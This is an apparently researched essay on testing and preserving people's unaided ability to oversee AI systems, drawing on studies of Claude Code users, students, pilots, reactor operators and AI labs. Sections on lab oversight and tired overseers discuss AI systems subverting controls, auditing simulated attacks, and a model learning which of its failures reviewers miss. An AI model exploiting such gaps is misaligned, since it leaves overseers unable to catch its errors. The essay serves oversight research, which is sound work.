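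An earlier Anthropic study measured how users' supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users who let the agent run and step in when something seems unusual. This differs from simply paying less attention, which should lead them to interrupt less. It could be a better use of an engineer's attention than approving every step.

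Other explanations are possible. People who reach 750 sessions chose to keep using the tool, and they may give it harder tasks that go wrong more often. The study, republished by The Greek Courier as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also acknowledges that manual approval was the default setting, so new users may have approved each action only because they had not yet changed it. People also interrupt when they change their minds, so an interruption is not evidence that someone caught an error.

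### Why usage records miss unaided ability

A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people. These records still include only work done with the tool, so having more sessions does not fill the gap that Fan identified.

Two engineers who ask an agent to fix the same fault can leave identical usage records, even if one studies the solution until she could fix the next fault herself and the other accepts it without studying it. The difference between them appears only when they have to work without the agent, and usage records don't cover that work because the agent isn't running.

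Researchers who infer learning from the style of a conversation can be wrong, because a student may ask for a complete answer and then study it carefully, or ask for an explanation and not read it. Fan describes an Anthropic analysis of 574,740 student conversations, which classified about 47% as direct, meaning that the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further engagement. Anthropic acknowledges that these labels cannot establish an effect on learning.

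Asking users whether they are satisfied doesn't solve the problem either. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for patterns of disempowerment. Mitchell and colleagues describe disempowering conversations as those in which a user's beliefs, values or actions become less aligned with reality, and report that users rated them favourably. So if staff at a benefits office like a program, the office can't conclude that their independent judgement is intact.

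Only about one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and the researchers found signs of actual harm less often than potential harm. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, and this vulnerability was associated with greater risk. Software development made up around 40% of the conversations and carried minimal risk, so the study is not evidence that engineers are losing their judgement at work. It also covers only the conversations, so it cannot show how well users reasoned afterwards.

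### Platforms that also test people

Some platforms both record how people practise and test them. Fan reviews a study by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) of 3.2 million interactions on an adaptive-learning platform, which chooses exercises to suit each student. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could answer. Their results rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of what they had retained.

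Anyone who saw only the unsupervised results would have concluded that students were learning more. The study did not randomly assign students to use AI, and other things changed in education over the same period. But if students had simply become weaker or less motivated, both sets of results should have fallen. Instead, they moved in opposite directions, as one would expect if some students were using AI to answer the unsupervised questions and learning less as a result.

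Yao studied data from 2018 to 2025 on 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise programming problems and enter rated contests. The data did not include information on who used AI, so Yao looked for a pattern that AI use would probably leave. People with this pattern solved more problems at the first attempt, needed fewer attempts overall and made fewer quick corrections.

The results depended on who the users were. Most did not appear in the records of two elite, supervised competitions that ban AI. Among them, those who showed the pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved less, by about 18 rating points (6% of the average gain) per standard deviation. Among users who did appear in those records, the association was smaller and could have been due to chance. Among recent entrants who reached the finals of the university competition, those whose practice had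 shifted further towards the pattern belonged to teams that scored higher without AI, though chance alone would produce an association that strong between five and six times in 100.

Yao suggests that AI replaces practice for some people and supports it for others, and that supervised qualifying rounds eliminate the first group. The results fit this explanation, but programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve. That could explain the finalists' scores without AI, although the association was weaker among finalists who started before AI tools were available. The Codeforces ratings are also an imperfect measure of unaided ability, because nobody supervises those contests and some people may have used AI. Finally, the change in practice did not coincide closely with the release of ChatGPT or of GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant.

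Chess offers cleaner evidence because tournaments ban computers, so a player's rating measures unaided play. Yao cites Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), who found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to choose every move, whereas a coding agent can take over the part of the work the programmer would have learned from.

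### Oversight inside AI laboratories

AI companies use their own systems to develop the next ones, and the figures they publish mostly measure output. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Google's parent company that AI generates half of Google's new code. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

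These figures are hard to compare because some count new code and others count merged code, and each company does its own counting. Anthropic also acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. None of the figures measures how well the companies' researchers understand the work.

Chan and colleagues define an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap from both sides. AI systems that do research can produce more code and experiments for people to review, while human researchers who do less of the work themselves "could lose the detailed, ground-level understanding" of systems and code that they need to find errors. Chan and colleagues also say that monitoring a large training run can depend on rules of thumb and quick interventions. People presumably learn much of this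 by monitoring training runs, so this knowledge could plausibly fade or never form if AI took over the monitoring.

The same paper gives reasons to expect the opposite. Researchers who no longer write routine code may have more time for checking. AI systems leave detailed logs and can work under constant monitoring that people would not tolerate, and other AI tools can help review their work. Chan and colleagues compare this with the move to higher-level programming languages, which freed developers from writing low-level instructions and let them build more complex software that still behaved roughly as intended. But they point out that errors are rare in compilers, the programs that translate those languages into machine instructions. The comparison is much less reassuring if an AI system's mistakes are more frequent or harder to find. Researchers might also spend the time they save on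 building more capable systems.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| AI writes half or more of the new code at some leading companies | The companies' own counts |
| Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development | Anthropic's estimate, using ratings by its own models |
| Researchers do less of the work by hand | Inference from the figures above |
| Researchers understand their systems less well | Inference, with some support from interviews with developers elsewhere |
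| More errors escape human review as a result | Inference |

Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. They propose that companies record how researchers spend their time, count how often AI systems subvert their instructions or controls, and look back at how effective past oversight was. Looking back at past oversight would take the most effort but comes closest to showing how often reviewers miss errors. It still would not show whether a reviewer missed an error because she lacked the knowledge, the time or the attention. A company could find out more with comprehension audits, which test whether people can explain the systems they are responsible for.

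### Asking people about their own skills

Surveys are the least expensive way to find out what people think is happening to them. In one survey of American health-care workers, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills because of AI. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper about letting developers adjust how independently a coding agent works, includes a survey of 21 experienced users of such agents. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of the code, and 13 about subtle faults getting through review. But most did not want to supervise constantly, and 11 preferred the agent to check with them only at important milestones.

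These surveys measure worry, which can overstate or understate how much skill people have lost. A nurse who has read about deskilling may fear a loss that she has not suffered. One of the accountants, by contrast, told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that while the software was running she had "no worries whatsoever" about relying on it. A survey of her department in 2014 would probably have found little concern, though the accountants were already losing their skill.

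People have trouble noticing that they have lost a skill because they often need that same skill to notice the loss. An accountant needs to understand tax reports to realise that she no longer understands the one in front of her. While the tool works, she also has no failures to learn from. Airline pilots and Turkish school pupils likewise overestimated what they could do unaided.

Survey questions about what people do are somewhat more reliable than questions about their ability. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 uses of generative AI at work. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. Respondents also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to checking and combining what the AI had produced.

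These answers are consistent with either complacency or good sense, since somebody who uses a reliable tool for an unimportant email is right to think less about it. The survey did not test whether anyone's trust was justified or whether anyone had become worse at thinking critically. It also collected answers from each person only once, so it cannot show whether confidence in AI reduces critical thinking or whether people who dislike checking come to trust AI more.

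The way people use AI also mattered in a survey of 1,943 American workers by Kim and colleagues (2026), cited by Yao. Workers who said that AI complemented their effort reported working harder after it arrived, but those who said that it replaced their effort did not. The workers again reported both how they used AI and how hard they worked, and someone who is proud of working hard may be more inclined to describe AI as a partner.

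Surveys by consultancies need extra caution because a firm that sells AI projects or training has an interest in the results. Their percentages are hard to interpret without knowing who was eligible to reply, how many did, and the exact wording of the question. "Are you concerned about losing skills?" and "Have you found a task harder without AI in the past month?" can produce very different figures from the same people. Answers to the second question are more useful to an employer because they identify tasks to test people on. However, a reassuring answer is a poor reason to skip testing, especially if it comes from staff who haven't had to work without the tool in years.

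## Measuring and maintaining unaided ability

An employer who wants to know what staff can still do without a tool has to test them without it. Gan and Gan describe how to run such a test. They describe the steps as proposed questions, not a validated standard, but most use methods that psychologists have relied on for decades.

### Testing a benefits office

The office first decides which error it wants officials to catch, such as a refusal in which the program counted the same income twice. It also decides how soon they must catch it and what information they would have during an outage. If an outage would cut off the link to tax records but leave officials with the claim form and payslips, the test has to leave out the tax records.

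Next, the office collects claims that none of the officials has seen and asks specialists to establish the right answer to each. Genuine cases of double counting may be too rare to fill a test, so the office can plant the error in some of the verified claims. Suppose it prepares 100 faulty claims and 100 sound ones. The scores will then measure only how well officials handle the kinds of error it planted.

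Each official works through one set of claims with the program and a comparable set without it. The office counts how many faulty and sound claims she flags in each condition and computes d′ for each. The test also needs a time limit, because d′ does not measure speed and an official who finds every error a week late cannot serve as a fallback.

Scoring the program alone on the same claims can show whether she uses it well. Suppose that, working separately, she scores the same as the staff in Gan and Gan's simulation and the program scores the same as the middle checker. Together, the staff and that checker caught about 91% of errors. If she catches only 80% with the program's help, at the same false-alarm rate, the program has added about 3.5 units of d′² instead of 6.25. She may be deferring to it when it is wrong, or both may be relying on the same records. Some of the shortfall could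 also come from the program giving her a plain yes or no instead of a graded score.

The office later repeats the unaided test with new claims and records how much unaided work and training each official did in between. If an official's trained skill falls from 2.46 units to 2.09 over a period with no unaided work or training, she has kept 85% of it. Chance errors in the first test can make skill appear to fade faster than it does, so Gan and Gan recommend scoring each test in two halves and using one half to correct for errors in the other.

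A fall in scores doesn't show what caused it. To help find the cause, Gan and Gan have designed, but not run, a study in which teams receive a checking tool in random order. Teams still waiting for the tool would serve as a comparison group, which the Polish colonoscopy study lacked. Researchers could also randomly give some teams extra training to test whether it prevents a decline.

### How large a test has to be

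With 100 faulty and 100 sound claims, the estimate of d′ has a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of about 0.25. Suppose an official flags 50 of the faulty claims and 5 of the sound ones, giving a d′ of 1.645. Her true d′ could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.16 to 2.13. At a 5% false-alarm rate, she would catch 31% of faulty claims at the low end of that range and 69% at the high end.

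Most of this uncertainty comes from the sound claims, because she flagged only five of them and might by chance have flagged three or eight. Using 400 sound claims instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16.

A test with 100 errors and 100 sound claims can detect a large loss of skill. The official in the opening example caught 70 errors in 100 unaided and later only 40. If she flagged 5% of sound claims both times, her d′ fell from about 2.17 to 1.39. The drop is a little more than twice the standard error of the difference. But Gan and Gan's simulated staff lose only 15% of their trained skill in a period without practice. For the middle checker, that is a loss of 0.37 units of d′², and a single test measures d′² with a standard error of about 0.8. To detect such a gradual loss, the office would need more cases, a longer interval between tests or combined results from many officials.

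An office that gives each official a 20-claim quiz once a year will learn very little about any one official's unaided ability. A few good scores may even do harm if managers take them as proof that this ability hasn't declined.

### Planted errors in live work

Airports plant fake threats in screeners' everyday work as well as in tests. Software known as threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener stops the bag, she gets a message that the threat was artificial, and if she lets it through, she gets a message that she missed one. The airport gets a running record of her hits and misses, and she gets practice at spotting objects she might otherwise not see for years.

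Airport screening shows that planted errors can work on a large scale, but they are harder to plant in other jobs. A screener looks at many bags, and the false picture changes nothing inside them. A planted error in a benefits claim has to agree with every document in the file, and the office has to remove it before it affects anyone's payment. The screening record also covers screeners using their normal equipment. If the machine marks suspicious objects automatically, the airport is measuring screener and machine together and needs a separate test with the marking turned off.

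Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results to judge performance. An official who fears for her job may look for the planted errors and neglect other kinds.

The method could extend to AI research. Gan and Gan suggest planting mistakes in verified analyses, such as a reversed sign, an unsuitable statistical test or test data leaked into the training data. Some plans for controlling untrustworthy AI systems have people audit the most suspicious outputs, and assume that the auditors recognise every attack they review. The researchers who evaluate these plans already produce simulated attacks, so they could test how many of them the auditors catch.

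### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Some regulators require practice as well as tests. *Conditions of licenses*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires licensed operators at power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep their active status. That is 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must complete at least 40 hours of shift work under a qualified operator before returning. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all required shift handovers, which should help restore situation awareness as well as skill.

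Operators must also pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses*. Both are part of a requalification programme that lasts at most two years and then repeats. In the standard version, operators rehearse some events every year, including a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, including the failure of an automatic control system. They can rehearse on a simulator, and those who perform badly go into accelerated retraining.

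The required shifts are a weak guarantee of skill without the tests. An operator counts as active if she works in a shift position that requires a licence and carries out its duties, which might be largely watching automatic systems. In the tests and rehearsals, she has to handle events that almost never happen on an ordinary shift.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings within the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they are to fly, or in an approved simulator. A pilot who falls short must make three more while a check pilot supervises, including a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The check pilot can require further manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient. The rule sets no minimum time for flying by hand, so a pilot can comply while leaving most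 of every flight to the autopilot.

Gan and Gan suggest that an organisation could copy three elements of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors people need to catch rather than on hours. This makes sense because an hour on difficult claims with known answers probably teaches an official more than a day of routine ones. To set the minimum this way, the office needs to have measured how quickly its staff lose skill.

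### Encouraging practice without counting it

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also tried to get pilots to fly by hand more often. It issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), after what Gan and Gan describe as an increase in manual handling errors. The alert recommended that crews turn off the autopilot and fly by hand when their workload was low, according to the NBAA (2013), a business aviation association. Airlines did not have to follow this advice or report how they responded to it.

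Three years later, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA could not tell whether the alert's advice had worked. The auditors interviewed officials and visited nine randomly selected airlines. The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time, but it was not in a good position to determine how often they flew by hand. It had not established whether airlines had given pilots more opportunities to fly manually since the alert.

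The auditors found a similar gap in how airlines prepared pilots to supervise automation. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess a pilot's monitoring beyond listening for call-outs, which pilots make when they act or notice a change. Industry experts suggested checking whether pilots detect a changed autopilot setting or a departure from the planned route, which amounts to planting an error in a simulated flight.

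The audit describes conditions in early 2016, three years before a new training rule became compulsory for airlines. A later FAA alert (2022) lists the 2013 alert as related guidance and says that airlines should reinforce the newer alert's contents in flight training and proficiency checks. Neither the audit nor the alerts show how much pilots fly by hand today.

A benefits office could easily end up in the same position. If managers tell officials to decide some claims without the program but record only the number of claims finished, nobody will know whether the officials did so. The busiest officials, who rely on the program most, will probably be the first to skip this practice.

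### How tired overseers could affect training

In an August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies build and use AI agents wears down the people who are supposed to supervise them. They ask developers and employers to give overseers' needs the same priority as the agent's capability. Their remedies for developers include making users record their own view first and grouping related actions so that users can review them together. Employers could schedule breaks, train people to notice when their attention is flagging, and stop setting targets that reward quick approval.

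The paper also describes how weak oversight could make later AI systems harder to oversee. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings and judge agents partly by whether users approve the work. A tired engineer may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If the developer counts the approval as a success, training will favour smooth plans, and the next version will produce more confident summaries that are easier to skim. Engineers then check even less carefully, so their approvals become less reliable evidence for the next round of training. A model could also learn which of its failures people tend to miss.

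Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility and do not demonstrate it in a working product. A direct test would train one version of an agent on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired reviewers, then compare how easy their errors are to catch. Developers can interrupt the loop by checking a sample of approvals against independent evidence. Mitchell and colleagues also note that companies increasingly train models on feedback from other models. This would reduce the damage from careless approvals, but also the influence of careful ones.

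Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. This difference is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. The experienced Claude Code users who approved more actions automatically and also interrupted more often may have been adapting.

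The paper's proposals for monitoring overseers measure behaviour, not ability. An employer could watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or for engineers who stop asking questions when the stakes rise. But an engineer whose reviews get shorter may have stopped reading, or may have become quicker at it. The employer could find out which by planting errors and checking whether she catches them.

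### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If the benefits official records her own decision before seeing the program's recommendation, she cannot anchor on that recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), as well as a button that people had to press to see the AI's suggestion and a delay before the suggestion appeared. Participants chose substitute ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

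People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they still accepted some. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

A later experiment, *Who Goes First?* (2022), found a drawback to judging first. Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-ray images with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing its advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Judging first may therefore replace some automation bias with attachment to one's own first idea.

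Neither experiment tested whether people kept their skills over months of use, so the evidence covers only what they do during the task. Judging first could plausibly preserve ability too, because the official would still decide every claim herself, but that depends on how hard she tries. If she knows the program's answer will appear a second later, she may enter a guess to get past the screen.

The recorded opinions would also give the office a continuous, inexpensive estimate of unaided judgement, at least for claims whose right answer it later learns. A sudden increase in wrong first opinions would be a reason to run a proper test.

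### Scheduled work without AI, and rotation

The case for regular unaided work rests mainly on research on skills in general. Gan and Gan cite a review of safety-critical professions which found that retention depends on initial training, practice or refresher courses, and how complex the task is. Airline pilots who had flown more recently flew more precisely by hand. None of this evidence comes from people who check an AI system's work.

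The hospital studies are closer to the question, but their results differ. The Japanese and Polish doctors both alternated between aided and unaided work, and only the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell. Neither study assigned doctors to different amounts of unaided work, so a hospital cannot use them to choose between one unaided day a week and one a month. The 20% rule from Park and colleagues' model does not settle that choice either.

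Practice also needs feedback. An official who decides ten claims alone every Friday may keep making the same mistake unless somebody tells her which decisions were wrong. Settled claims with known answers are better for this than new ones because she can see the correct decision as soon as she has made hers.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff. The term covers two arrangements, and the paper tests neither. Moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same job gives them practice in it. Moving them between different jobs may relieve fatigue, but it leaves less time to practise each one. An engineer who switches to a new program every month may be more alert but know none of the programs well enough to find a fault quickly.

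### Comprehension audits

Many AI researchers now direct agents that write most of the code, so a company may want to know whether anyone understands the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes an audit similar to a doctoral oral exam. Independent auditors with access to the company's code choose a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They prepare in secret, then call in the people responsible for the work at short notice.

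Those people meet for perhaps 90 minutes to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display files but not to answer questions. They must know the design, the code and the process thoroughly, and be familiar with the findings. They do not need to explain what inside a model causes its behavior, because researchers in general cannot yet do that.

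The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. If failures recur, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company withdraws the affected releases. Individuals face no punishment, which Bodkin and colleagues hope will discourage bluffing.

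#### How much a few audits can reveal

If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, a 99% chance requires 90 audits, and 17 audits would find no failures about 42% of the time. Random audits are good at finding a widespread loss of understanding but can easily miss a single dangerous project. Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors choose projects that show warning signs.

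One such sign is a fall in human comments on new code. In a large sample of open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues compared the second quarter of 2026 with early 2024, before coding agents were common. Human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for changes without it. We can't tell from comment rates alone whether reviewers are paying less attention or have less to say about each line because changes have become longer.

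#### What a pass would mean

A team passes if at least one member can answer each important question. This suits collaborative research, but it could hide the weakness of the accounting firm that lost the one person it had trained in the tax rules. Bodkin and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that after an expert leaves an important project, the others get about two months to show that they understand it.

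Understanding a system also differs from noticing its faults. A researcher might explain an experiment's design perfectly and still overlook a reversed sign in the code. Planted errors would test whether the researcher notices such faults, while an audit can find gaps that planted errors would miss, such as a design decision nobody remembers making.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has real-world experience with these audits and propose a trial run without binding penalties. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise covers testing what staff understand. The auditors would need to be experts, and few experts are independent of the companies they would examine.

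### Which measures preserve ability

No trial has yet shown that any of these measures preserves experienced overseers' ability while they work with AI. Each measure is supported by a different kind of evidence.

| Measure | Effect on unaided ability | Effect during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Practice and refresher training | Maintains skills in other safety-critical work; the amount needed alongside AI is unknown | Not the aim |
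| Scheduled work without AI | No decline in one hospital study, a decline in another; no trial has varied the amount | Removes the tool's help |
| A tutor that gives hints, not answers | No detectable loss among Turkish pupils; no test on experienced overseers | Better practice results |
| Judging first | Untested | Less acceptance of wrong advice, and in one experiment also of right advice |
| Planted errors | Plausible where people get feedback; untested for AI oversight | Airports use them to measure and train screeners |
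| Staff rotation | Untested for AI oversight | May reduce fatigue |
| Comprehension audits | Untested | Untested |

An organisation can act before better trials are available. Practice is the sensible first choice because it has maintained skill in many other kinds of work. The organisation should test its staff before and after the practice, since a schedule that works for pilots may be too light or too heavy for people who check claims.

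### What practice costs, and who pays

Working without a tool is usually slower. If officials decide 40% fewer claims on days without the program, one such day in ten reduces the office's output by 4%. Families then wait longer, and a manager under pressure to clear a backlog will see the practice day as the easiest thing to cut. Staff may also resist it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, so a company that sells AI tools has a commercial reason to leave such features out.

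Unaided practice can also harm the people the staff serve. The 44 colonoscopy trials that Spadaccini and colleagues described suggest that if a hospital withheld the AI aid from 100 patients so that its doctors could practise, the doctors would find adenomas in about eight fewer of them. Most of the missed growths would be small, but these patients would bear a risk mainly for the benefit of future patients who might be treated during an outage. It is hard to see how a hospital could justify this without telling the patients who bear the risk.

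Some ways of practising avoid most of this harm. The official can decide a claim herself, then run the program before the letter goes out, which takes longer but gives the family the benefit of both. A radiologist can read a mammogram before turning on the AI's marks, as the readers in the Swedish trial did. Repeating the inspection in a colonoscopy is harder because it prolongs the examination, but doctors could practise on recordings in which the growths are already known. The engineer can look for faults in a copy of the program that no customer uses.

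These substitutes are useful only to the extent that they resemble the real work. Finding growths in a recording, for example, does not exercise the doctor's skill at moving the camera to expose hidden folds of the bowel. For such skills, the hospital may have to choose among using simulators, having doctors examine some consenting patients unaided, and postponing non-urgent examinations whenever the aid is unavailable.
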